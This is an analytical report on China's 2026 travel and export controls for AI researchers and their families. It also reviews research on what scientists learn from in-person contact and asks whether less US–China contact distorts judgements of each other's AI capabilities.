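China has for years restricted travel by nuclear scientists, important university researchers and executives of state-owned companies. In some cases the limits also affected their families, according to 吳 (2026), in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk's *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*. Nusca says the usual method is to hold people's passports. The news in May 2026 was that these restrictions had reached private companies.

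Travel restrictions may have reached some companies earlier. In *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026), from the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報, an unnamed executive at a well-known AI chip company said that staff with access to secrets had been under travel restrictions for several years, and that even a trip to Hong Kong needed strict approval. This is one anonymous account, but it doesn't come from Bloomberg, and it suggests that the controls spread outwards from the most sensitive hardware work.

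The same control reduces research contact more when applied to AI. Nuclear weapons scientists do most of their work in secret, so foreigners would learn little from them at a conference. Leading AI researchers at private companies, however, have often published their work, released models for anyone to download and presented papers abroad. Many of them also took their jobs without expecting the travel rules that come with secret state work.

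### Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The company began in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Within two weeks, several Chinese ministries had opened an investigation, according to the magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026). In April 2026, the Chinese office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it was an independent company again.

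There is less evidence for the limits on the founders' travel than for the decision on the sale. CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises companies on export controls, cites press reports from March 2026 that the authorities had barred the chief executive from leaving China. Nusca reports that the authorities stopped the co-founders from leaving. If these reports are correct, China could stop specific people in AI at the border about six months before the new border rules took effect, and before its regulator had formally ruled on the sale.

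The guidance and the passport reports came at least nine months before the Meta deal, so Manus can't have been the original reason for the travel limits, though it may have hastened what followed. 荣 thinks the case gave an important push to China's AI export controls. According to Newtalk's account of Bloomberg's September report, however, there is no evidence that it directly caused the travel limits on AI staff and their families. The deal showed that a company could move its staff and then sell itself to an American buyer, and controls on technology alone would do little to prevent the staff from moving.

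### What the September border rules allow

Premier Li Qiang signed the Regulation on Exit and Entry Administration on 22 July 2026, and the government published it on 31 July, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). Most of the regulation's 19 articles cover matters unrelated to AI, such as safety warnings, false visa applications and the agencies that help people emigrate.

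Article 4 lists three groups of Chinese citizens whom the authorities may bar from leaving the country. The table follows the bilingual text in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

| Who can be barred | Who decides | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| People punished with administrative detention for document fraud or for crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
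| People who break the law abroad in ways that endanger national security and interests | A department of the central government, or the government of the person's home province | Six months to three years after their return |
| People who break rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry and other central government departments | No time limit given |

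Only the last group is relevant to AI researchers. The authorities can use this clause only if the person has broken a rule and the breach may endanger industrial or technological security. Song and Guan conclude that no one may be barred solely because of their occupation or employer. Article 4 therefore does not cover a DeepSeek engineer who has broken no rule, however valuable the engineer is to the country.

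Describing the regulation as a general ban is therefore misleading. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP story, opens by saying that China had imposed "sweeping travel restrictions on its citizens", but the details that follow are narrower. Before the rules took effect, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, tried to calm such fears. It said the measures were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

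The text is consistent with that reassurance, but it gives officials wide discretion. A breach only has to be one that "may" endanger technological security, and government departments decide this without a court. Under Article 6, they must normally tell the person in writing the facts and reasons for the decision and how to challenge it, but they can skip this if notice might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, said in The New Indian Express' *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026) that national security is now defined so broadly that people could easily face a ban without these protections. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that outsiders would learn how China uses the rules only once there were cases.

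Yet this clause is narrower than a power the government already had. Under Article 12 of the 2012 exit and entry law, central government departments can stop a citizen from leaving if they think the departure may endanger national security or interests. The citizen need not have broken any rule. Chongqing Municipal Government's *Prohibited Exit Situations* (2026), a list that predates the September rules, gives other grounds, including unfinished criminal sentences, unsettled civil cases and unpaid wages.

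The approval system that Bloomberg described probably rests on the 2012 law, on pressure through employers, or on both. It was in place by May, and it applied to people because of their importance, not because they had done anything wrong. Repealing the September rules would therefore not necessarily free anyone on the list. 吳 treats those rules as the legal basis for the later tightening. CISTEC reads the new Article 4 as a clear legal basis for bans on anyone who might threaten national security, whether or not they have broken export rules, but that description fits the 2012 law better.

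Article 3 could affect conference trips in a more routine way. Travellers must give true reasons for their applications and may have to show officials documents and electronic data. Anyone who issues an invitation letter supporting an application is responsible for the letter's accuracy. These rules may add only paperwork for a researcher travelling just to present a paper, but they add a risk for one who also plans to interview for a job at an American company.

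American researchers may also worry about visiting China. Chong mentioned Min Zin, an American political analyst whom Chinese authorities detained in Yunnan in June 2026. The US government said the detention was improper, while China said Min Zin was suspected of breaking Chinese law. The case has no known link to AI. The renewed science agreement has a clause on detention and exit bans, but it may not protect AI researchers because the agreement isn't meant to support AI development.

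### The reported extension to families

On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported, again citing anonymous sources, that agencies had begun telling some AI figures about wider travel limits. The limits covered well-known start-up founders and the heads of strategically important companies. The spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives whose work the government considers critical to national security now also needed approval, even for a short trip.

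Bloomberg's sources did not describe a complete ban, and it was unclear whether the same rule applied to the families of everyone on the list, according to Newtalk. Two of the sources said agencies had already told several people about the requirement for relatives, the Ukrainian site Internetua reported from the same Bloomberg article. These reports indicate that some families need permission, but they don't show that any have been refused.

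The chip executive who spoke to 星島日報 faced travel limits, but close relatives could still leave the country and children could apply to study abroad as usual. This doesn't contradict Bloomberg, which reported that the rule applied only to certain people, but it is a reason not to assume that the practice is widespread.

Nothing in Article 4 allows the authorities to bar people because of a relative's job. If the report is right, the family rule must rest on some other power or on informal pressure. Its likely purpose is to make emigration harder. A founder whose spouse and children are in Hangzhou has a strong reason to return from a conference in Singapore, so officials may be more willing to let the founder go. But a person who has to put a whole family through an approval process may decide that a week at a conference isn't worth the trouble.

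### When a conversation might count as an export

China limits who can travel, and it has also begun to define more closely what expertise they can take with them. Outbound investment rules in force since 1 July 2026 restrict "dispatching technical personnel across borders" in relation to prohibited exports, as quoted in translation in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. They also cover technical guidance and training. The rules are fairly clearly meant to stop a company that may not sell a technology abroad from sending the engineers who understand it instead. They affect foreign postings and new overseas offices much more than trips to present papers.

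Which technologies count depends on China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 23 of them in AI. According to 荣, the draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these conditions:

- its computation reaches at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training;
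- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

A company would need a licence to export restricted technology. Prohibited exports would include models trained on what the government classes as the country's core data, and powerful agents built mainly for defence and similarly sensitive uses. A temporary requirement to register exports already applies. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, have registered, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an article republished by 凤凰网 from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster.

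The draft would have little effect on much of ordinary science. It exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and it provides for nearly automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources and for work on international standards. 荣 gives DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as examples of how the exemption would work. V4-Pro ranks in the top ten, but anyone can download it, so the new controls would barely affect it. ERNIE 5.0, which has more than two trillion parameters, is closed, so it would not be exempt.

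It isn't settled whether a Chinese researcher who discusses unpublished work with a foreign colleague is exporting technology. A DeepSeek engineer could safely explain the paper on V4-Pro, but a colleague from Seattle may ask what went wrong during training, which the paper may not cover. 荣 describes the real targets of the rules as sales of technology, foreign licensing, changes in who controls a company, and the installation of unreleased models abroad. On that reading, a conversation beside a conference poster is safe. Song and Guan are more cautious, and advise companies to ask whether "oral communications" could amount to a cross-border transfer and to set clear limits on what travelling staff may discuss.

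Government officials said one reason for the September rules was that some people illegally transfer technology overseas after leaving the country, according to an official question-and-answer text carried by Zhitongcaijing (2026). Breaking the export rules can now lead to an exit ban of no fixed length, so cautious companies will probably follow the stricter advice. NeurIPS and the IEEE similarly went further than US rules required.

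### Why a short list can matter

Officials choose which researchers need exit approval based on their strategic value, and those researchers tend to know the most. Keeping even a few dozen of them at home can therefore affect what Americans learn about Chinese AI more than keeping home the same number chosen at random would.

Suppose a delegation of 1,800 people from China, about the number who registered for ICLR in Rio, includes 40 who helped train their companies' best models. If the authorities kept 40 randomly chosen delegates at home, on average only about one would be from this group. If they chose people by strategic value, all 40 of the group could be missing. Either way, the delegation would shrink by only about 2%, so attendance figures would look almost the same.

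An American attending would see the difference more clearly. If they talked to 20 randomly chosen members of the full delegation, they would have about a 36% chance of meeting at least one of the 40. If all 40 stayed home, the chance would be zero. Counts of joint papers would not show this loss of contact either.

The real loss may be smaller than it seems. People who know a company's most valuable secrets usually have the strictest duty to keep them, and a founder at a summit may offer little beyond prepared remarks. Colleagues who are not on the list may also know much of what matters. Still, senior people are better able than a junior engineer sent in their place to explain why a company chose one direction over another and to commit it to working with someone abroad.

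The list could also change where people work. According to Newtalk, Bloomberg suggested that engineers might have to choose early in their careers between sensitive work in China and a life abroad. Tom's Hardware adds that Chinese researchers already abroad may be less willing to return. Damien Ma, who directs the Carnegie Endowment's China centre, told a Singapore newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent, according to Nusca. If fewer return, the United States may gain researchers, but the two countries may lose some of their strongest ties, because those who moved back to China used to keep writing papers with their American colleagues.

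### What remains unknown

The Chinese government hasn't said how many people are on the list, though Bloomberg's sources expected it to grow. It is also unclear which agency makes the final decision, and whether the list now includes many university AI researchers or only those in the few sensitive posts that had controls before.

Nobody outside the system knows how often officials refuse a trip, and needing approval doesn't necessarily stop researchers from travelling. If officials approve 95 out of 100 requests within a week, the policy mainly serves to keep track of researchers. But if approval takes three months, a researcher can miss a conference without being refused, as can happen with a slow American visa check. People who expect a refusal may also never ask, so even an official refusal rate would understate the effect.

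It is also unclear whether conferences get easier treatment than business trips. The licences proposed in October for joint research and standards suggest that the government wants some exchange to continue, but they cover technology and would not give anyone permission to travel. Chinese researchers as a group can still go abroad. When IJCAI met in Bremen in August 2026, nearly three months after Bloomberg's first report, China had more registrations than any other country. This is good evidence that there is no general ban, but we can learn almost nothing from it about the people on the list.

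The NeurIPS meeting that opens in Sydney on 6 December won't settle the matter either. Some researchers may stay away because of the Chinese boycott call in March, and an absence alone wouldn't show which rule had caused it. Conference organisers could learn more by comparing the lead authors listed on the main Chinese model reports with the people who collected badges, year by year and in several countries. They could also count the invited speakers from Chinese companies who withdrew or asked to appear by video, which would at least show whether the people who know most have stopped coming.

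## What do researchers learn in person that papers do not tell them?

Researchers who work side by side learn which details of a method matter, how long to persist with it and whether to believe the results. Even a short meeting can start a partnership that would not have begun otherwise. The best evidence for this comes from physics, biology and political science, not AI laboratories. AI researchers can share code and whole models, so they probably need less contact than experimental physicists do to copy a technique. They may still need it to judge which techniques are worth copying.

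### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2000) followed a group of physicists in Glasgow who were trying to repeat a Russian measurement of sapphire's quality factor, or Q. A sapphire crystal can vibrate for a long time, as a bell does, and the more slowly the vibration dies away, the higher the Q. Physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors.

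For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported values for sapphire as high as 400 million. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow got much above 50 million. The time a vibration takes to fall to about 37% of its original size shows how big that difference is:

decay time = Q ÷ (π × vibrations per second)

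Q measures how slowly a crystal's vibrations fade. At 40,000 vibrations per second, typical of these small crystals, the amplitude takes 53 minutes to fall to about 37% of its starting value if the Q is 400 million, and less than seven minutes if it is 50 million. The crystal hangs in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, and any friction with the thread or its clamp drains energy and makes the Q look lower than it is.

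In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. A Russian physicist whom Collins calls Chekhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They didn't get a high reading on either visit. Chekhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of hanging it, but never got a reading above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and told them the piece was not as good as he had said.

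They still believed him. He came back in June 1999 with another piece of sapphire, and after a week's work they measured a Q of over 100 million. They got a similar result with American-grown sapphire, so the high Q did not depend on a special Russian crystal. By September, a member of the group had repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Collins defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that scientists can pass on through personal contact but haven't put, or can't put, into words or diagrams. He distinguishes five kinds, and several details of the sapphire work fit more than one.

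| Kind | What it means | Example from the sapphire work |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Someone keeps a trick secret, or a journal has no room for it | Chekhov halved the time spent pumping out air before trial runs |
| Mismatched salience | Each side focuses on different details, so neither knows what to explain or ask | Chekhov hung the crystal on a very short thread |
| Ostensive | People can show it but can't describe it adequately | The right amount of grease on the thread |
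| Unrecognised | Someone does the right thing without knowing that it matters | Parts of how the Russians chose and prepared the thread |
| Uncognizable | People can do it but can't say how, as with speaking grammatically | None, because both groups already shared the basic habits of physics |

The Moscow group had already published some of this. Their book recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal, and it included a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, which a reader could easily have taken for a simplified sketch. The Glasgow group had used steel piano wire and a commercial laboratory grease. They switched to silk and lard after watching Chekhov, who sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose. A longer paper might not have helped them much, because they would still have had to guess which details to take literally.

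The leader of the Glasgow group said they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a value after getting it several times in a morning. Chekhov would keep measuring for days, changing one thing after another by tiny amounts, before he believed a result.

The Glasgow visitors also learned to trust the Russian result. Western physicists had few ties to Russian laboratories and found it hard to tell which ones were good. The care the visitors saw in the work convinced them within a few days in Moscow, and that confidence kept them going through months of failure. Collins argues that this trust came before the replication and made it possible, whereas scientists usually think of replication as a reason to trust a result.

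This is a single case, and visits were not the only way to succeed. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently repeated the Russian result, using tungsten wire. Some of the failures that winter were also not due to a lack of skill, because the piece Chekhov left behind was poor.

### What a missed conference costs

Far more researchers meet at conferences than get to spend a week in a foreign laboratory. A hurricane gave economists a chance to measure what one large conference contributes.

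The American Political Science Association cancelled its 2012 meeting in New Orleans because of Hurricane Isaac, less than 48 hours before it was due to start on 30 August. It had already published the programme, so there was a list of people who would have met. *Lost in the Storm*, by Campos, Leon and McQuillin, compares what these people did later with the record of the association's three previous meetings. Like the studies of the China Initiative, it also uses a comparison group that the cancellation did not affect, in this case participants in a similar Midwest conference that went ahead every year. The data cover 17,467 academics, and the count of later papers leaves out pairs who were already presenting a paper together.

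The cancellation lowered a participant's chance of later writing with someone else on the programme by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reports 548 joint papers instead of an expected 624, though the published study counts pairs of co-authors, not papers. The loss was clearest among people at different institutions, and too small to detect among colleagues at the same one, who could meet anyway. When people on the cancelled programme published together, their papers appeared in journals ranked about five places lower on average.

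The cancellation had no detectable effect on how many papers people published overall. Some probably found other co-authors, although the evidence for that is weak. If the same happens in AI, a professor in Ohio who never meets a possible partner from Nanjing may publish just as much with someone in Michigan, but that person can't explain how a laboratory in Nanjing works.

Chai and Freeman (2019), in *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery*, studied much smaller meetings. At a Gordon Research Conference, 80 to 150 scientists spend a week together at a remote site. They discuss unpublished research and have free time in the afternoons to talk, according to Gordon Research Conferences' *About GRC*. Chai and Freeman matched 1,254 attendees of 15 of these conferences in biology, held between 1992 and 1995, with biologists who worked on similar topics and had similar records but did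 not attend.

Attending increased later collaboration with other attendees by 9.4% among people who had never worked with any of them, and by 19.5% among those who had. Junior researchers gained the most. Those who had published their first paper within the previous ten years were 64% more likely than senior attendees to collaborate with other attendees afterwards.

These estimates are less reliable than those from the hurricane, because people looking for collaborators may be more likely to attend. To correct for this, Chai and Freeman predicted attendance from each person's experience, distance from the venue and similarity to the typical attendee. But those factors could also affect collaboration directly. When they analysed everyone together, regardless of earlier ties, they found no significant effect.

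Doctoral students find it especially hard to satisfy American visa officers, so if junior researchers do gain most from meeting in person, today's obstacles fall on the people with the most to lose. Li, an analyst at the Singapore research institute RSIS, expects elites to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers move less. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li says in ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026). This is a forecast, and nobody has measured the effect.

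In *Colocation and Scientific Collaboration* (2012), Boudreau, Ganguli and colleagues tested the effect of brief meetings by randomly assigning researchers at Harvard Medical School to different rooms at an information event about a grant. According to Campos and colleagues, two people in the same room were 75% more likely to apply for the grant together than two people in different rooms. Unlike the people in Chai and Freeman's study, these researchers had not chosen whom to meet. However, they all worked within one medical school and its hospitals, so none of them had to collaborate across a border afterwards.

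Joint work is only an indirect sign of learning. *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* looks at citations among scientists who served together on grant review panels at the National Institutes of Health. They cited each other more for up to ten years afterwards, and the effect grew with the number of times they had met. AI researchers review conference papers, but mostly online, so the benefit may be smaller.

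Researchers also hear news early through conferences. Chai and Freeman interviewed 18 life scientists, and one in France recalled hearing about microRNAs (small molecules that regulate genes) in a train station on the way to a conference, long before any publication. AI researchers usually post papers online before a conference, which shortens this head start, but it could still be long for work that companies never publish.

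### The boycott of German scientists

The largest historical case began in 1914, when the First World War divided Europe's scientists into two camps. After the war, scientists from the Allied countries kept colleagues from Germany and the other Central Powers out of most international meetings until 1926. Germany sent no delegates to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1920 or 1924, but it sent 106 in 1928.

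In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) used the arrival stamps on journal issues in Harvard's library to measure how much access scientists lost. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before World War I, about 500 days in 1917, and still around 100 days in the early 1920s. The British journal *Nature* went from 10 days to 27.

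They then examined 35,126 papers, counting only references to research from the previous five years. The share of references to work from the enemy camp fell by 0.22 relative to the share to work from the author's own country, or about 85% of its pre-war level. Scientists went on citing the enemy's pre-war research as before, so they probably cited less of the newer work because they did not know about it, not out of hostility.

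Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on output by comparing fields that had relied on research from the other camp with fields that had relied on research at home. Before the First World War, American biochemists drew heavily on leading German research, while American biologists relied much more on American work. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Across all fields, scientists who had relied on the other camp's best work also produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations. The losses were at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%.

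This case was much harsher than today's because scientists lost access to journals as well as contact with colleagues. It is also hard to tell how much each loss mattered. Journals arrived much faster during the boycott than during the war, yet the citation gap was slightly wider, at 0.25 compared with 0.22. That could mean that meetings mattered, but the difference is small, and a paper from the early 1920s could still be missing German research from the war years.

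The opposite happened when the Soviet Union collapsed and mathematicians elsewhere gained access to research that had been hidden from them. In *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis found that in areas where Soviet mathematics was strong, scholars began to cite more of it and to work in larger teams. This too shows the value of access to research, but it is weak evidence about meetings themselves.

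AI researchers can still read each other's papers, so the 30% loss after 1914 is a poor guide to the effects of reduced contact now. The finding about the top 1% may be more relevant. Iaria and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty today is recognising the best research among the millions of papers published each year. A colleague in another laboratory can help by saying which new methods people there have tried and kept.

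### What AI papers leave out

No study has catalogued what AI papers omit. The list below is therefore a reasoned guess, and some papers include much more than others.

| Subject | What a paper usually gives | What someone on the team could add |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The run that worked | Which earlier runs failed, and why |
| Data | Its amount and general sources | How the team cleaned, selected and mixed it |
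| Safety tests | The scores | Which results would actually delay a release |
| Confidence | The main claim | Whether the team would bet its next model on it |
| Staff | The authors' names | Who did the central work |

Failed runs matter for the same reason patience did in Glasgow. Suppose a new training method is unstable and works only one time in ten. A team that gives up after five attempts has a 59% chance of never seeing it work. If the team knows the odds and plans for 30 attempts, that chance falls to 4%. Collins proposed that papers should report how many attempts a result had taken and how many it still takes, which AI researchers could do in a sentence.

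Hearing about other researchers' failures may be especially useful in China. David Cheng, an American investor at the firm DCM who visited Chinese AI companies in 2026, heard that the United States has more than ten times as much usable computing power as all Chinese laboratories combined. According to a summary of his notes published on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (2026), this leaves Chinese laboratories little capacity for exploratory runs that might fail.

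Americans who visited Chinese laboratories in the spring of 2026 learned some things that papers rarely mention. One reported in the newsletter Interconnected (2026) that interns do much of the core work. Most are doctoral students who stay for one or two years, and they have full access to data and computing power. Papers may list them as authors without showing how much responsibility they have. Azhar and Petrovic, whose account of visits to 14 AI and robotics laboratories also appeared on 虎嗅网, found that several accept a change to their models only if it improves efficiency by at least 20%. A laboratory that has not adopted an idea may therefore have considered it and found the gain too small.

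The hosts of such visits decide what to show, and a guest who spends an afternoon in each laboratory can't check much of it. Many of the most useful conversations also never become public. In *Eight Days in China*, White describes many of the discussions on one such trip as private and credits the trip with deepening ties built up over several years. Those ties may help White, but they do little for American researchers who weren't there.

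The Glasgow physicists also had a visitor who was free to show them everything he knew. Engineers at AI companies usually don't have that freedom, so they may withhold much of what Collins calls concealed knowledge, however often they meet other researchers. A casual conversation is more likely to reveal what a team thinks is important or has doubts about.

### What travels without people

Much of what researchers once had to travel for now reaches them online:

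- Preprints often appear months before the conference.
- Code gives exact instructions for the parts of a method that its authors choose to release.
- Open-weight models are the finished product itself, not just a description of it.
- Recorded talks preserve the speaker's explanation and emphasis, though viewers usually can't ask questions.

Collins expected this kind of packaging to reduce the need for tacit knowledge. He described "turnkey" methods, which let people repeat an experiment without mastering the craft behind it. Code does this well because the settings of a training run are numbers that anyone can copy, unlike the amount of lard to put on a silk thread, which nobody could state exactly.

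Azhar and Petrovic give the example of multi-head latent attention, a difficult technique that DeepSeek introduced and that was in use across the industry within a year. It cuts the memory a model needs to keep track of a text by 93%. Chinese laboratories published their work openly and built on each other's releases. However, Cheng observed that the same laboratories constantly hire each other's researchers. Those researchers may have brought some of the know-how with them, so the example doesn't prove that papers and code were enough.

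Open models reveal less about how to build the next one, because someone who downloads a model gets the result of training, usually without the data or any record of what went wrong. The company that releases the model may also learn from doing so. In an interview republished by 虎嗅网, Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who visited Chinese laboratories in April 2026, said that Chinese teams had learned from frequent releases what developers want from open models. The teams gained this tacit knowledge from users without having to meet them.

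People can also keep in touch online, but the two countries may not benefit equally. Interconnected reports that the interns at Chinese laboratories spend a lot of time on X and can discuss technical subjects in English, although most have never studied abroad. Cheng concluded that people in Chinese AI study the United States in far more detail than Americans study China. If both are right, Americans may depend more on visits to learn about the other country.

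### How far the older evidence carries over

The conference studies probably apply best to AI, because AI researchers also find partners at conferences. But the effect could be much larger or smaller for American and Chinese researchers. About four fifths of the political scientists worked in the United States and had other chances to meet. An American and a Chinese researcher have fewer, so missing a conference could reduce their chances of working together by more. Even if they do meet, visas and funding rules may stop them from working together.

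None of these studies tested whether contact helps people, let alone governments, judge a rival's abilities correctly. The sapphire case comes closest, because the Glasgow physicists had to decide whether to believe a foreign group's claims. They judged mainly by how carefully the Russians worked, and they were right. But Collins notes that it would have been very easy to cheat, for example by putting a false time scale on the record of the vibration. A visitor to an AI laboratory who relies on the hosts' apparent competence and honesty runs the same risk of being deceived, and officials in Washington or Beijing then have to decide whether to believe the visitor.

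## Does less contact make each country misjudge the other's AI capabilities?

Less contact probably hasn't made either country much worse at judging AI models the other has released, because people on both sides can use and test them. Mistakes are more likely about companies' unreleased models, computing power and plans. Nobody has measured whether American and Chinese judgements of each other's AI capabilities became less accurate as contact fell. The argument that they did rests on theory and a few surprises, the best known being the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025.

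### From fewer conversations to a faster race

The argument is that when researchers in the two countries talk less, each government becomes less certain how capable the other side is. Officials would then plan for the worst case, that the rival is level or ahead. They would push their own laboratories to work faster and reveal less, which would make the rival more uncertain too.

There is good evidence that contact has fallen, but hardly any that the fall has made people less certain about the other country's AI capabilities. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) concludes from games about AI development that people with only public information are likely to have a limited or flawed view of events. That is plausible, but the designers of a game decide how much to hide from the players. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the state of Chinese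 AI capabilities among its open research questions, so at least some specialists don't think the answer is obvious. A fairly easy direct test would be to ask analysts who regularly talk to Chinese researchers, and analysts who don't, to predict how well the next Chinese model will score, and then compare their accuracy.

Theory only partly supports the claim that uncertainty about a rival's capabilities leads to racing. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that are developing a dangerous military technology and can give up some safety to do better in the race. In the model, states that learn a rival's true capability compete less if the gap between them is large and harder if it is small.

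*Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a similar model, in which a moderately hostile country that is behind doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up, but a very hostile one that is close behind may cut corners on safety. So if the race is close, it could be more dangerous for the countries to know this than not to.

Contact might still help each country judge the other's motives. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that what one side considers reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. A country that builds a large computing cluster in case its rival does the same may seem to be preparing to attack. Someone who has known the people involved for a long time might be able to tell whether the cluster is a hedge or preparation for an attack, which benchmark scores can't show.

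### How uncertainty changes the odds

An invented example shows why uncertainty could matter even if nobody's best guess changes. Suppose American analysts estimate that the United States leads China by 7 months, and that their errors follow a bell curve. The chance that the United States is really behind is the part of the curve below zero:

chance of being behind = Φ(−estimated lead ÷ standard error)

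Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, and the standard error is the typical size of the analysts' mistakes.

| Invented example | Standard error of 3 months | Standard error of 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate of the lead | 7 months | 7 months |
| Chance of being behind | 1% | 22% |
| Chance of leading by more than 14 months | 1% | 22% |

Suppose that racing does 10 units of harm and always works, while being behind without having raced does 100. If the standard error is 3 months, the expected harm from not racing is about 1 unit, so racing isn't worth it. At 9 months it rises to about 22 and racing looks sensible, even though the best estimate is still a lead of 7 months.

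But the chance of a very long lead has also risen by the same amount, and an official could use that to argue for slowing down. In this example, uncertainty is a reason to race only because being caught behind is so much worse than racing unnecessarily. Defence planners often see it that way, but others in the same government may not.

How much contact would help depends on what the analysts know already. If two estimates are independent, the standard error of the best combination is:

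combined error = 1 ÷ √(1/a² + 1/b²)

where a and b are the two standard errors. Suppose that conversations with Chinese researchers also suggest a lead of 7 months, with a standard error of 9. If the analysts already have good tests, with an error of 3 months, adding the conversations lowers it only to about 2.8, and the chance of being behind goes from 1.0% to 0.7%. If their other information is as vague as the conversations, the error falls from 9 months to 6.4 and the chance from 22% to 14%. Contact therefore matters most for questions that nobody can answer by testing a model.

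### Who saw DeepSeek coming?

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before answering. According to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, hardly anyone had heard of the company before R1 caused American technology stocks to lose $1 trillion in value.

People who followed Chinese AI already knew DeepSeek well by January 2025, though the public may not have. In May 2024 its V2 model set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. In November it offered a preview of R1, and the American newsletter ChinaTalk published a translation of a long interview with its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In December the company released V3, the model on which it built R1. The accompanying technical report, in English and free to read, put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, the figure that investors panicked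 over a month later. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, praised V3 on X as soon as it came out and remarked on its tiny budget.

R1 was also less of a leap than the reaction suggested. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, on which R1 scores 139.3. OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, scores 136.6, and its o1, from December, scores 142.7. R1 therefore scored higher than a model OpenAI had released four months earlier, but lower than one it had released the month before. The gap was smaller than usual, but China had not caught up.

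Lack of attention explains this surprise better than lack of contact. DeepSeek's papers and models were online, much of the material was in English, and some Americans had noticed it. More contact might have drawn attention to DeepSeek sooner, since a friend in Hangzhou could have said which laboratory to watch. But even contact at its 2019 level might not have reached the company. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution later found that more than half of the researchers on DeepSeek's main papers had never studied or worked outside China.

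The aftermath offers some evidence that companies hurry when a rival gets closer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. However, he was responding to a model that everyone could inspect, so this is an example of information, rather than uncertainty, speeding up a race.

The effect on secrecy was mixed. Altman soon said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source, and in August 2025 the company released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. In China, the reported travel advice to AI leaders came about five weeks after R1's release. Beijing seems to have become more protective because it now had AI work worth protecting, an explanation that doesn't require it to have misjudged the United States.

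### Testing models instead of meeting people

The American government has since tested the leading Chinese models regularly through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. That November, CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model so far, though still behind the leading American models.

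Its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 shows how such an estimate works. CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school exams, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ:

chance of solving the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models and the difficulty of the tasks in 16 benchmarks by finding the values that best fitted the models' results. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. By this measure, the first American model as able as V4 was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

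DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months. Most of the difference comes from the choice of tests. These are some of CAISI's results:

| Test | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
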